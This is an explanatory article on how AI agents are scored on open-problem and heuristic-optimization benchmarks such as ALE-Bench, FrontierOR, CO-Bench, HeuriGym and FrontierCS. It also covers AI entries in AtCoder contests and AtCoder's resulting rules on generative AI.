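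EinsteinArena, a public platform where AI agents work on open problems, instead updates the reference as agents improve on it. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a live leaderboard on which a submission must beat the current leader by a set minimum to take first place, so that rounding differences don't change the order. In 11 dimensions, the kissing record had stood at 582 spheres for about 40 years before rising to 592 and then 593, and agents on the platform raised it to 604. An arrangement of 600 spheres would have been a record when the platform opened in March 2026, but no longer by May. A leaderboard of this kind shows the current best result, but it is a poor way to compare an agent tested in March with one tested in May.

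A reference score that is updated over time also needs to start from the best known result. Bianchi and colleagues count eleven new records, including one on a problem related to the prime number theorem, where agents raised the score from 0.921 to 0.995. The 0.921 was AlphaEvolve's result, and according to the same paper, people already had substantially better solutions. The agents therefore improved on AlphaEvolve but may not have set a record.

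### Pass marks and capped scores

HorizonMath (Wang and colleagues) sets a pass mark for problems that ask a model to beat a known record. In one problem, the model fills seven rows with six whole numbers each, starting at 0 and rising. No two pairs of numbers may have the same difference, where each pair comes from a single row. The goal is to make the largest number in the table as small as possible. The best published table has a largest number of 112, so the model must reach 111 or less to pass. A valid table that only matches the record fails, as does a table that breaks the rules.

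A pass on such a problem has a clear meaning if the published record is up to date, but the pass rate does not distinguish between models until some of them pass. Under this rule, all seventeen configurations in the Endless Exam, with and without tools, would have scored zero on the 30 published records, although their average relative quality ranged from 0.07 to 0.998. A pass rate also hides the size of an improvement. Measured against 5,041, the Schur constructions of 2021 and July 2026 would each count as one pass. Wang and colleagues partly address this by also ranking passing solutions by how far they beat the record.

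Whether a pass matters depends on the problem. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* records that the organisation removed this problem from its set of open problems in July 2026. An AI had solved it during the pilot phase, but Epoch AI decided the problem was not notable enough for the benchmark, regardless of the solution.

Capped scores give partial credit for solutions worse than the reference and no extra credit for better ones. *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark in which models write heuristics, averages min(1, c*/c) over the valid answers, where c is the cost of the model's solution and c* is the cost of an expert's. If the expert's solution has a cost of 100, a model's solution scores 0.8 at a cost of 125 and 1 at a cost of 80. Without the cap, the second would score 1.25. The cap hides how far a model has beaten the expert, and *HeuriGym* notes that an uncapped version could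 measure this.

A cap limits how much weak references can distort the scores. With tools, Astra and Opus 5.5 each matched or beat all 39 generated references in the Endless Exam, so a cap would have given both full marks on those problems. Opus 5.5 led overall by 180 to 143 because of a few very high ratios. With a cap, Astra would have led by 99.9 to 99.3.

Uncapped ratios also mean different things in different families. Each independent row added to a trifference matrix triples the number of strings, and therefore the score. Three mutually orthogonal 10×10 Latin squares, which nobody has found, would score 1.5 because the reference is a set of two. It took 26 years to raise the six-colour Schur record by one, and a model that found the new colouring first would have scored 1.002.

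## Ranking AI agents against human contestants in ALE-Bench

Heuristic programs are harder to score than mathematical objects because there is usually no published record to compare them with. Their results depend on their inputs, and a contest organiser can generate new inputs that nobody has solved before. ALE-Bench, the suite by Imajuku and colleagues, scores an AI system's program by where it would have placed among the people who entered the original contest.

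The problems come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests (AHCs), which the Japanese company AtCoder runs 10 to 18 times a year. Each contest has one new optimization problem and attracts around 1,000 people, including professionals in the field. Short contests last about four hours and long ones one to two weeks. Contestants can keep submitting better programs until time runs out.

AtCoder built the benchmark with Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, and supplied the test data and final standings. The full version has 40 problems, 23 from short contests and 17 from long ones. A "lite" version has ten of the more difficult problems, five from each type of contest. An agent can run its programs as often as it likes on public test cases (50 in the full version), generate more cases, and look at pictures of its solutions. It then submits one program per problem for a single private evaluation on hidden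 cases. Nobody may help the agent once it has received the problem.

### From route length to performance

In ahc006, the pickup-and-delivery task, each test case lists 1,000 food orders, each with a restaurant and a destination on an 800 × 800 map. The program has two seconds to choose 50 orders and plan a route that starts and ends at the office in the centre and visits each chosen restaurant before the matching destination. The courier can carry any number of meals at once. The distance from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) is |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|, as on a street grid.

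A route of total length T scores

round(10⁸ / (1000 + T)).

A route of length 4,000 therefore earns 20,000 points, one of 3,500 earns 22,222, and one of 3,000 earns 25,000. Shortening the route from 3,500 to 3,000 adds more points than shortening it from 4,000 to 3,500 (2,778 against 2,222), which slightly offsets the greater difficulty of finding late improvements. The program's total is the sum of its points over 100 test cases. If it breaks a rule or exceeds the time limit on any case, the total is zero.

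A program that found a route of length 3,500 in every case would have a total of 2,222,200. ALE-Bench finds the place this total would have earned in the final standings of the original contest and converts it into AtCoder's "performance", a number that usually lies between 0 and 3,500 and works much like an Elo rating in chess. A performance of 2,000 is roughly what one would expect from a contestant whose level is 2,000. The human average is 1,260, and about 8.5% of human results reach 2,000. On ahc006, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting (o4-mini-high) had a performance of 2,472 after four hours, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had 1,322.

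AtCoder calculates a contestant's performance from their place, their current rating and the ratings of everyone else in the contest. ALE-Bench simplifies this by using only the place. It gives an agent the performance that a person in that place received, and interpolates between neighbouring places where ties have left gaps in the list. It also omits the adjustment AtCoder makes to keep performances below 400 positive, so an agent's performance can be negative. The places appear to be accurate. When the team submitted an agent's program for another problem, ahc039, to AtCoder's website, it came 5th there too, which corresponds to a performance of 2,880.

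Adding up raw scores works for ahc006 because all the test cases are about the same size. It would work badly if some cases were much larger than others. Suppose a program scored 1,000 in one case and 1,000,000 in another. A 10% improvement would change its total by 100 in the small case and 100,000 in the large one, so the small case would hardly affect the ranking.

Some contests avoid this by normalising the score for each test case. In ahc017, where lower raw scores are better, a contestant's normalised score for a case is the lowest raw score anyone achieved divided by the contestant's own. In ahc016, where higher raw scores are better, it is the contestant's raw score divided by the highest. In ahc025, it depends on the contestant's rank in that case, so the size of a lead makes no difference.

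With scores like these, adding an agent to the standings can change everyone else's results. If the best person scored 900 on a case in ahc016 and an agent scores 1,000, the person's normalised score falls from 1 to 0.9. ALE-Bench therefore recalculates every human contestant's score before it ranks the agent. The agent is not allowed to see the human scores used in this calculation.

### Average performance and rating

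ALE-Bench summarizes a system's results over many problems with its average performance and an AtCoder rating. AtCoder uses this rating to rank people, and good results raise it far more than bad results lower it. This suits people, who can choose when to compete. If bad results lowered the rating much, people might submit only when they expected to do well, and they would have less reason to try risky ideas.

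A benchmark doesn't need these incentives because every system attempts every problem. Imajuku and colleagues strongly recommend average performance over ratings, partly because one exceptional result can inflate a rating. After four hours of refinement per problem on the full version, o4-mini-high's rating of 2,104 put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants, but its average performance of 1,520 put it in the top 22.3%.

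| | Average performance | Results of 1,600 or more | Results of 2,000 or more | Results of 2,400 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 1,520 | 32.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| People rated 2050–2150 | 1,653 | 56.2% | 22.5% | 4.0% |
| People rated 1600–1700 | 1,408 | 33.9% | 6.5% | 0.2% |

The model had slightly more outstanding results than people with a similar rating, but far fewer good ones. Its performance on individual problems ranged from 791 to 2,545. It reached 2,000 on six problems, all of which came from short contests and suited simulated annealing.

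Ratings also depend on how many contests they cover, so they can understate a system's ability as well as overstate it. On the ten lite problems alone, the same o4-mini-high runs placed the model in the top 31.2% by average performance but only the top 48.2% by rating. The lite problems are harder, which lowers both its average and its rating. But a system with ten results also has fewer chances of an exceptional one than a system with 40, which hurts its rating more than its average.

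The average has a drawback too, because small mistakes can lower it considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote programs that ran for 1.98 seconds when the limit was 2. Small variations in running time pushed them over the limit in a few test cases, which reduced the score for the whole problem to zero. The model's performance was 123 on one such problem and −70 on another. Its average was 1,352 over all 40 problems, but about 1,422 over the other 38. Imajuku and colleagues let these results stand because human contestants run the same risk.

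### Results on the benchmark

In the first experiments, from June 2025, each of 22 models had up to five attempts to write a program that ran correctly, with no chance to improve it afterward. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an average performance of 1,044, and GPT-4o reached 585. Both were below the human average, and no model reached 2,000 on any problem. Four models then had up to four hours per problem to revise their programs using the scores on the public cases. Each gained more than 400 points, and o4-mini-high rose from 841 to 1,520.

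Sakana AI also built a specialised scaffold called ALE-Agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its prompts include advice on standard techniques, such as how to design the small changes that simulated annealing tries. At each step, it takes the most promising program it has not yet revised, has the model generate 30 different revisions in parallel, and tests each on 50 cases.

On the lite version, the basic agent's average performance was 1,167. Adding the advice and more rounds of revision raised this to 1,264, and adding the wide search raised it to 1,879, equivalent to the top 6.8% of human contestants. With the wide search, the agent wrote about 1,000 programs per problem at a cost of $100, up from $11. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better search method and how much from making more attempts. OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, reached only 903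 with the same model, and its low costs suggest that it often stopped early.

The team ran each configuration only once, and ten problems are few enough for one of them to decide a comparison. *KAPSO* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports an average of 1,909 on the same ten problems, 30 points more than ALE-Agent. On ahc016, KAPSO's performance was 2,022 and ALE-Agent's was 1,457, a difference that adds about 56 points to KAPSO's average. Without that problem, ALE-Agent would have had the higher average, even though KAPSO did better on most of the problems. The paper warns that so few contests may make the results noisy.

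The current version of the official results page, Sakana AI's *ALE-Bench Leaderboard* (2026), is dated 21 March 2026. Models get a fixed number of attempts, from one to 16, whereas the 2025 experiments set a time limit. For the single-attempt score, each model writes 15 programs, and only the one with the median score on 50 local cases counts. A model is therefore unlikely to rank highly because of one lucky program.

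By July 2026, Stanford University's AIMS Lab had a database of ALE-Bench results for 102 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. It records only whether each program produced valid output within the limits, which most of the leading models now do more than 95% of the time. The rate was 100% for GPT-5.1 Codex at its high setting, 98% for o4-mini-high and 96% for Claude Fable 5. These rates should not be read as a ranking, because they don't reflect the quality of the solutions, which ALE-Bench is meant to measure. A program that delivers 50 meals by a very long route is as valid as one that finds a short route. Epoch AI, which republishes the official results, shows average performance by default.

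### AI systems in live contests

ALE-Agent has also competed alongside people in new contests, with AtCoder's permission and under the name fishylene. An early version came 154th in AHC046, with a performance of 1,915. In AHC047, on 18 May 2025, the agent came 21st out of more than 1,000 contestants. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent found a fast way to estimate scores, and that a more varied set of moves for simulated annealing took it from 82nd place to 21st.

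In July 2025, an OpenAI model competed in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, an annual event for the world's best contestants. OpenAI sponsored the event. According to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*, the model worked without human help for ten hours under the same rules as the finalists. It led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for the model, a margin of 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

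ALE-Agent won its first contest five months later, beating 804 people in AHC058, a four-hour contest on 14 December 2025. Contestants had to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on up a hierarchy. Investing in the higher levels pays off late but multiplies production, and a program that changes one step at a time can easily get stuck with a poor overall plan.

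The organisers expected good programs to explore many overall plans quickly and then refine the best ones. ALE-Agent used simulated annealing with some very large moves that each rebuilt a big part of the plan. It rebuilt these parts with a greedy method, which makes the choice that looks best at each step, and it gave machines some value even before they were running. The agent made its first submission two hours into the contest and immediately took first place. It briefly fell behind yosupo, the eventual runner-up, but regained the lead after about two and a half hours and kept it.

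Sakana AI says the cost was about $1,300, including 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. Its account of the contest includes comments from two experts. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models and was stunned by the result. Nochide still considered people better at the careful reasoning needed for the greedy part, but thought the enormous number of trials gave the agent an advantage that people don't have. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests and is a co-author of the ALE-Bench paper, said that ALE-Agent had previously tended to choose methods the problem setters expected and do well by implementing them efficiently, but that this time its method was better than the one they had in mind.

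One win does not show that the agent was reliably better than the top contestants. Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2,592 for it, which would be 66th among active users, and ratings give the most weight to the best results. The lowest rating in AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026), which profiles the 12 people in the next World Tour Finals, is 2,904. In their profiles, the Georgian contestant nikaj gave "Not letting AI win" as the aim for the year, and yosupo had added ChatGPT Pro to a list of respected programmers.

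At the July 2026 finals, OpenAI's agent won the heuristic contest easily this time. The contest ran over two days, with an overnight break in submissions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who won and also beat the agent, and based final scores on test cases not used in the provisional ranking. Nobody won the extra prize. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers had chosen a problem designed to help people succeed. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. At the award ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for this contest and one for the separate exact-algorithms contest.

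OpenAI has published less about its method than Sakana AI has about its own. During the exact-algorithms contest, an OpenAI researcher described the system competing in it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold for using more computation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The system had no internet access.

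### What an agent's rank means

A rank measures the quality of the final program, which has to run within the same limits whoever wrote it, but not how much work went into finding that program. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises their code a dozen times at most in a four-hour contest. An ordinary AI model can make about 100 revisions in that time, and ALE-Agent generates hundreds or thousands of programs. ALE-Bench limits the time an agent has to write its program but not the computing power it uses, so a high rank may partly reflect heavy use of computing power.

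Someone who only wants a good delivery planner may not care how many programs the agent discarded. But a rank in the top 6.8% doesn't mean the agent reasons about the problem as well as a person with the same rank. Nochide drew the same distinction in commenting on AHC058, which the agent won without showing the insight Nochide thought the problem required.

The comparison with long contests has a different weakness, which is that the AI systems had at most four hours for every problem, while people had between 199 and 367 hours for the long ones. On the lite version, ALE-Agent's average performance was 2,285 on short problems and 1,474 on long ones. On the full version, o4-mini-high had a smaller gap, with 1,677 on short problems and 1,307 on long ones. Imajuku and colleagues conclude that AI systems still struggle to match the more sophisticated solutions that people develop over a week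 or two, but some of the gap may come from the systems' shorter time. The two-day final in 2026 is better evidence on longer contests, at least for OpenAI's system, because both sides had the same amount of time.

Agents in ALE-Bench also lack some information that human contestants had. Contestants in a live AHC can see one another's scores. If the leader is far ahead, the others know a much better method exists and can sometimes guess what it is. ALE-Bench leaves out the live standings because AtCoder treats them as confidential. In short contests, people could also test several programs on the cases that decided the final ranking. In ahc006, for example, each contestant's highest score during the contest counted, whereas an agent has to choose its program before it sees any results on those cases.

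Other differences favour the agents. The earliest problem dates from March 2021, and an agent can use methods and software that did not exist then. AtCoder's older contests ran on slightly slower computers, although rerunning some old programs on newer ones barely changed their rankings. Past problems and solutions are public, but the team found no sign that this had inflated the 2025 scores.

The rules of a live contest can also favour the agent. By the time of AHC058, which ALE-Agent won, the rules allowed people to ask an AI for ideas, code and help with bugs, but not to set up a system that automatically generated programs and improved them using their scores. ALE-Agent had special permission to use such a system.

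The human results in ALE-Bench never change, so a performance of 2,000 on a given problem means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2025, which makes it easier to compare models of different ages. But the ranks can't distinguish between programs that beat every person in the original contest. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes an agent whose program did this on ahc039, where the task is to draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that meets certain conditions. The program scored slightly lower than the best programs by other AI systems, but all of them would place first and get the same performance, because ALE-Bench calculates performance from the place alone.

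Raw scores can still separate such programs. Imajuku and colleagues suggest using them to rank AI systems against one another, and they expect this to keep the benchmark useful after AI has overtaken people. But a lead of a million points may be huge in one problem and tiny in another, so comparing systems across problems would require a new common scale.

### AtCoder's new rules

AtCoder at first welcomed AI as an aid for contestants. In its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC*, from June 2025, the organisers worried mainly about people who automatically generate many programs and keep the best. They thought this could be extremely powerful in short contests and would make the results depend mostly on computing resources.

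A year later, it had become difficult to ban such methods without banning AI more broadly. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) notes that some ordinary chat services now repeatedly test and improve code in response to a normal prompt. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) bans generative AI in short contests, starting with AHC070 on 29 August 2026, with a few exceptions such as code completion and translation. The organisers wanted results to depend on people's own reasoning and experiments, and feared that contestants who could afford more expensive AI plans would have a large advantage.

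For long contests, which require much more code, AtCoder plans one division for people who don't use AI and another for people who do. Both would work on the same problem and appear in the same standings, but have separate ratings. AtCoder's survey of contestants, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), proposes excluding ALE-Agent and similar systems even from the AI division. AtCoder sees the AHC as a contest in which people solve problems, not build AI systems. It may later offer an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, so that all contestants have the same AI and the same budget for it.

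These changes also affect how useful newer contests would be for a benchmark like ALE-Bench. In the standings from the year before AHC070, there is no way to tell how much of a person's result came from AI. Short contests under the new rules should better measure what people can do on their own.

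## Suites that ask agents to design algorithms for hard optimization problems

ALE-Bench can rank an agent against human contestants because about 1,000 people entered each contest. Most optimization problems have no scores from human contestants, so other suites compare an agent's program with a commercial solver, a published algorithm or an expert's quick attempt. Agents seem nearly as good as human experts in some of these suites and much worse in others.

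### One evaluation from start to finish

*FrontierOR* has 180 tasks, including bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few identical bins as possible. The agent gets a description of the problem in plain English and the formats of the input and output files. It writes a Python program that may use one processor core for up to an hour on each instance. The program may call the solver Gurobi, which also supplies the reference solutions. The program must first pass a test on a tiny instance, and it fails if it crashes, breaks a rule or produces a solution more than 10% worse than Gurobi's.

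The task also has five large instances. An agent that is allowed to revise its work can make up to 20 attempts on one of them, the development instance. After each attempt, it learns which rules its solution broke and how its objective value and running time compare with Gurobi's. The other four instances stay hidden until the final grading.

The verifier then checks whether the solution to each hidden instance is feasible, meaning that it satisfies every constraint. If it does, and smaller values are better, its gap is

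g = (f − f_G) / |f_G|,

where f is the solution's objective value and f_G is Gurobi's. The solution is good enough if g is at most 0.01. The suite's main score, quality–time efficiency (QTE), is the share of instances with a feasible solution that meets this limit and took no longer to find than Gurobi's.

On one of the large bin-packing instances, Gurobi found a packing with 53 bins in 162 seconds. A packing with 54 bins has a gap of 1/53, or 1.9%, and fails. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a program for this task without any practice, and both programs started from 54 bins and reached 53. GPT-5.3-Codex's program took 306 seconds, which was too slow for QTE, while GPT-5.6 Sol's took 6.6 seconds.

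GPT-5.3-Codex's program decides how many items of each type go into each bin. GPT-5.6 Sol's uses column generation, a standard method that works with patterns, where a pattern is one way to fill a bin. There are far too many patterns to list, so the program starts with a few and repeats two steps:

1. It finds the cheapest mix of the patterns it has, allowing fractions of a bin. This calculation also gives each item a price, which is roughly what one more such item would add to the number of bins.
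2. It looks for a new pattern whose items have a total price above 1, the cost of one bin. Such a pattern is a bargain, so the program adds it to the list.

When no bargains are left, the program chooses a whole number of bins of each pattern on its list.

Success on the development instance does not always carry over to the hidden ones. In one task, a revised program passed on the development instance but ran past the one-hour limit on all four hidden instances, which the original program had passed. In another task, which involved scheduling, revision turned a program that was 8.4% to 13.5% worse than Gurobi on the hidden instances into one that beat Gurobi on all four.

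### FrontierOR's two baselines

Twelve models wrote a program without practice, meaning that they could fix crashes but got no information about the quality of their solutions. Claude Fable 5 did best with a QTE of 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 22%, and LLaMA 4 Maverick came last with 4%. Fable 5 found no feasible solution on 31% of the large instances, a feasible but too poor solution on 9%, and a good solution too slowly on the other 21%.

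Across the models, the most common errors were wrong or missing constraints and output in the wrong format. One task is to schedule power generators that all start switched off, which limits how much they can produce in the first period. Qwen3.8-Max's program limited the increase in output between later periods but left out the limit for the first period, and it had a generator produce 167 units where the limit was 140. Fable 5's errors were more often programming mistakes.

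A model could also fail because it misreads the English description. To test this, FrontierOR gave five leading models the exact mathematical formulation as well as the English description on 50 tasks. Their average QTE barely changed, from 28.6% to 27.5%. Fable 5 gained about nine points, but three of the other four models did worse. For most of these models, the harder part seems to be choosing an algorithm and writing it correctly.

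Gurobi's own solutions are not always close to optimal. In 471 of 900 reference runs on large instances, Gurobi reached the one-hour limit before it could prove its solution optimal. Half of those runs with a known gap ended at least 24.3% away from the best bound Gurobi had proved. On the suite's 50 hardest tasks, Fable 5 found good solutions less often than on the full set (53% against 60%), yet its QTE was higher, at 51%. This is because Gurobi used nearly the full hour on these tasks, so Fable 5's programs could take almost as long and still count as fast enough.

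Human experts designed special algorithms for many of these problems, and FrontierOR reproduces one from each task's source paper. Measured against Gurobi, these algorithms have a QTE of 63% on the full set, compared with 39% for Fable 5. When the published algorithms replace Gurobi as the reference, Fable 5's QTE falls to 22%, but the share of instances on which its solution is good enough falls only from 60% to 58%. Fable 5's programs therefore fall short of the experts' algorithms mostly in speed rather than in solution quality.

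The FrontierOR team took Fable 5's programs for the 50 hardest tasks and had GPT-5.6 Sol revise them in three scaffolds. QTE on the hidden instances rose from 51% to between 76% and 78%, compared with 67% for the published algorithms on the same tasks. The comparison is rough because the team rewrote the published methods in Python and sometimes had to replace tools that the originals used. The 95% confidence interval for the best scaffold, CORAL, also runs from 69% to 86%, and some of the FrontierOR team helped build CORAL. Still, these figures don't seem to show that agents with feedback are far behind the published methods.

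A competition in January 2027 will test agents under tighter conditions. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) describes a main track that allows only open-source solvers and gives each program between ten seconds and five minutes per instance. Each solution's score will be its relative quality, capped at 2. The competition should show how much the agents' programs depend on Gurobi and on long running times.

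### CO-Bench and FrontierCO

CO-Bench compares agents with people. Sun and colleagues took its 36 problems mainly from OR-Library, and the test set has 6,482 instances. Each program gets ten seconds per instance on a single processor. The researchers wrote the human baseline programs themselves, spending up to 30 minutes on each problem. They had published widely in related areas and could use search engines, software libraries and AI.

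The score on an instance is

s = min(|h|, |h*|) / max(|h|, |h*|),

where h is the submission's objective value and h* is the best known one. For a solution worse than the best known one, this is simply its relative quality. As printed, the formula would also mark down a new record: a route 20% shorter than the best known one would score 0.8. The benchmark's code normalises each task in its own way, according to *SpecEvo* (2026), a paper on cheaper evolutionary code search that uses the suite. Infeasible solutions and timeouts score zero.

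The experts averaged 0.803. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 0.842 in a FunSearch scaffold with up to 64 attempts per problem. A simpler scaffold that kept revising the best program so far averaged 0.840 and outscored the experts on 25 of the 36 problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model without revision, at 0.650. Gurobi scored 0.316.

The agents' main weakness was producing solutions that violated the problems' constraints. The experts' programs gave valid solutions to every test instance on 61% of the problems, while those by o3-mini in FunSearch did so on 50%. The agents also relied on familiar methods. On the travelling salesman problem, for example, o3-mini improved its program by speeding up the search for nearby cities, adding random changes and finally introducing simulated annealing.

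A month later, *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, came to a less favourable conclusion. It compares AI methods on eight well-known problems with the best specialised software for each, such as LKH-3 for the travelling salesman problem. Programs have up to an hour per instance on one core. The easy set has 239 instances that once challenged researchers but that specialised solvers now handle well. The hard set has 177, many with no known optimum. Its largest travelling-salesman instance has ten million cities, whereas the largest instance in CO-Bench has 11,000 variables.

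FrontierCO's score is the primal gap, which for positive costs equals 1 minus the CO-Bench formula. A route 25% longer than the best known one has a gap of 20%, and an infeasible solution counts as a gap of 100%. The human-designed solvers did clearly better overall. Language-model agents beat them in some cases, but the agents' results varied widely, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability to judge which algorithms work well.

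FrontierCO also tests neural networks that earlier researchers had trained for particular problems. Their results can depend heavily on the choice of instances. One of these networks, LEHD, had a gap of 0.72% on a standard travelling-salesman benchmark, but 10% on FrontierCO's easy instances and 77% on its hard ones.

### HeuriGym and the Quality-Yield Index

*HeuriGym* only includes problems whose most-cited paper had fewer than 1,000 citations in May 2025. This excludes problems like the travelling salesman problem, which a model may do well on because it has seen many programs for it. The suite has nine problems with 218 instances in total, and the problems include assigning airline crews to flights, designing protein sequences and laying out the wiring of computer chips. The model writes a program, sees the results on about five small demonstration instances, and can revise it over ten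 rounds. The final evaluation uses larger instances that the model hasn't seen.

Its main score combines two figures. Yield, Y, is the share of instances with a valid solution. Quality, Q, is the capped average relative quality of the valid solutions, measured against an expert program's. The Quality-Yield Index is

QYI = (1 + β²)QY / (β²Q + Y).

A larger β gives more weight to yield. HeuriGym uses β = 1, which reduces the formula to the harmonic mean, 2QY/(Q + Y). A program that solves 80 of 100 instances with an average quality of 0.6 has an index of 0.96/1.4, or about 0.69. A program with a quality of 0.95 but a yield of 0.3 has an index of 0.46, well below the ordinary average of 0.63. A few excellent solutions therefore can't easily make up for many invalid ones.

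Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest index in the 2025 evaluation, 0.62, against 1 for the experts. A model would get the same score if it matched the experts on 45% of instances and failed on the rest, or if it always gave valid solutions with a quality of 0.45, so the score does not mean that Gemini's solutions were 62% as good as the experts'.

Most failures came from broken constraints. OpenAI's o4-mini-high produced output for every instance within the time limit, but found valid solutions for only 74.8% of them within ten rounds. Feedback helped considerably. On a pickup-and-delivery problem with time windows, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index was 0.42 with five demonstration instances and ten rounds. It fell to about 0.24 with only one round, or with ten rounds but no demonstrations.

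Three evolutionary scaffolds made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, even though each produced hundreds of programs. All three ended with an index of about 0.45. *HeuriGym* attributes this mainly to the scaffolds' failure to pass error messages and the verifier's results to the model. One of the three, EoH, also appears in FrontierOR, where it did receive the verifier's messages and raised QTE on the hardest tasks from 51% to 76%. The two suites used different models and problems, but the contrast fits that explanation.

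### OPT-BENCH: learning from earlier attempts

*OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models improve their solutions more when they can see their earlier attempts. Twenty of its 30 tasks come from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and include predicting house prices and classifying the sentiment of a text. The model repeatedly improves a program for each of these tasks. The other ten are classic NP problems such as graph colouring, with five instances each. The model answers these directly instead of writing a program to solve them, so they test search and reasoning more than algorithm design.

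The suite counts the tasks on which a model does better with its history than without it. After 20 steps, the history had helped GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks but on only two of the ten NP problems. For the machine-learning tasks there is also an improvement rate,

IR = (1/n) Σ αᵢ/βᵢ,

where αᵢ is the new result on task i, βᵢ is the result it is compared with, and n is 20. Grok 3 had the highest rate over the starting programs after 20 steps, 1.29. As in the Endless Exam, one very high ratio can raise this average a lot.

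The obvious failure on the NP problems was an invalid answer. When models had access to their history for 20 steps, the rate of these failures ranged from zero for o3-mini to 34% for Qwen2.5-72B. OPT-BENCH has no separate human score, so it provides little evidence of how close models are to experts. An AI agent wrote the starting programs for the machine-learning tasks, and four experts then corrected and refined them.

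### Partial credit in FrontierCS

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains 156 problems, 107 from programming contests and 49 from computer-science research. Most contest problems have a known best answer, so the team modified them to make the best answer unknown. Scores usually run from 0 for a trivial program to 100 for an expert's.

In one problem, the program has to discover a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to 1,000. It submits a sequence of 1,000 numbers, learns how many are in the right position, and tries again. The score is

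100 × (Q_base − Q) / (Q_base − Q_ref),

limited to the range from 0 to 100, where Q is the number of queries the program needs. A simple strategy needs about 10,000 queries (Q_base) and the expert's about 6,000 (Q_ref), so a program that needs 8,000 scores 50. One that needs 5,000 scores 100, the same as the expert.

On the contest problems, human experts averaged 95.4. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best model tested in December 2025, averaged 29.4 on its first attempt and 52.1 on its best of five attempts. On the research problems, Claude Opus 4.5 led on the first attempt with 29.4, and GPT-5.1 Thinking led over five attempts with 47.2.

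Some of this gap comes from the suite's design. The models could not run their code or see any results before submitting it. More importantly, each contest problem had to pass a review that required the expert's solution to be much better than the best model's. Problems on which models already matched experts were therefore unlikely to be included. The scores show that experts were far ahead on many problems, but not how common such problems are.

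The models often wrote programs that worked but used a weak algorithm. Gemini 3.0 Pro beat the trivial program on 65% of the contest problems, despite its low average. In another problem, the program must pack shapes made of unit squares into as small a rectangle as possible. GPT-5 Thinking tended to store its packing as a list of moves, the required output format, which made overlaps and free space hard to find. About 30% of its attempts were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. Mang and colleagues then added one sentence telling the model to track the rectangle in a grid. Invalid attempts fell to about 10%, and nearly 80% of attempts scored between 80 and 85. The model was evidently able to write the better program but tended not to use a grid unless told to.

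### FrontierCS 2: beating the code from a published paper

*FrontierCS 2*, the successor to FrontierCS, is closer to everyday research. For 47 of its 48 tasks, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took the code released with a research paper, deleted the part containing the paper's contribution, and asked agents to write something better. The other task is an original code-breaking challenge.

One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generation. Most of the running time goes into a calculation called attention. SVG-EAR does the most important parts of this calculation exactly and estimates the rest. The code that chooses the parts and makes the estimates has been removed, and an agent has five hours to write a replacement. It can submit patches along the way and gets a score for each on a development set. It never sees the removed code or the final tests, and at the end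 it must choose one patch for grading.

A run passes only if this patch meets every threshold on every test. For SVG-EAR, the new code must take at least 4% less time than the authors' code, and three measures of image quality must stay within narrow limits. An exact copy of the authors' code would fail the time requirement, so a failed run can still be as good as the published method.

Each of 12 agents tried all 48 tasks once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of them (58%), and no other agent passed half. Sixteen of the tasks had no passing run.

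Each run also gets a combined score from 0 to 100, but a higher score than the authors' code is not always a pass. The combined score lets strength in one respect make up for weakness in another, and a pass does not. A task called KV Compaction shows how this can happen. The agent's code compresses a language model's working memory of an article, and the model then answers questions about it. If the compressed memory is the same size as the authors', the score for an article is

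100 × a × (0.75 + 0.25e), with e = 0.5 + log₁₀(r)/6,

where a is the share of correct answers, r is the speedup over the authors' code, and e cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the authors' code gets 80% of the answers right. At its own speed, r is 1 and e is 0.5, so it scores 70. A patch that is ten times as fast but gets only 78% right scores 71.5. It has the higher score, but it would fail if the threshold for accuracy were 80%.

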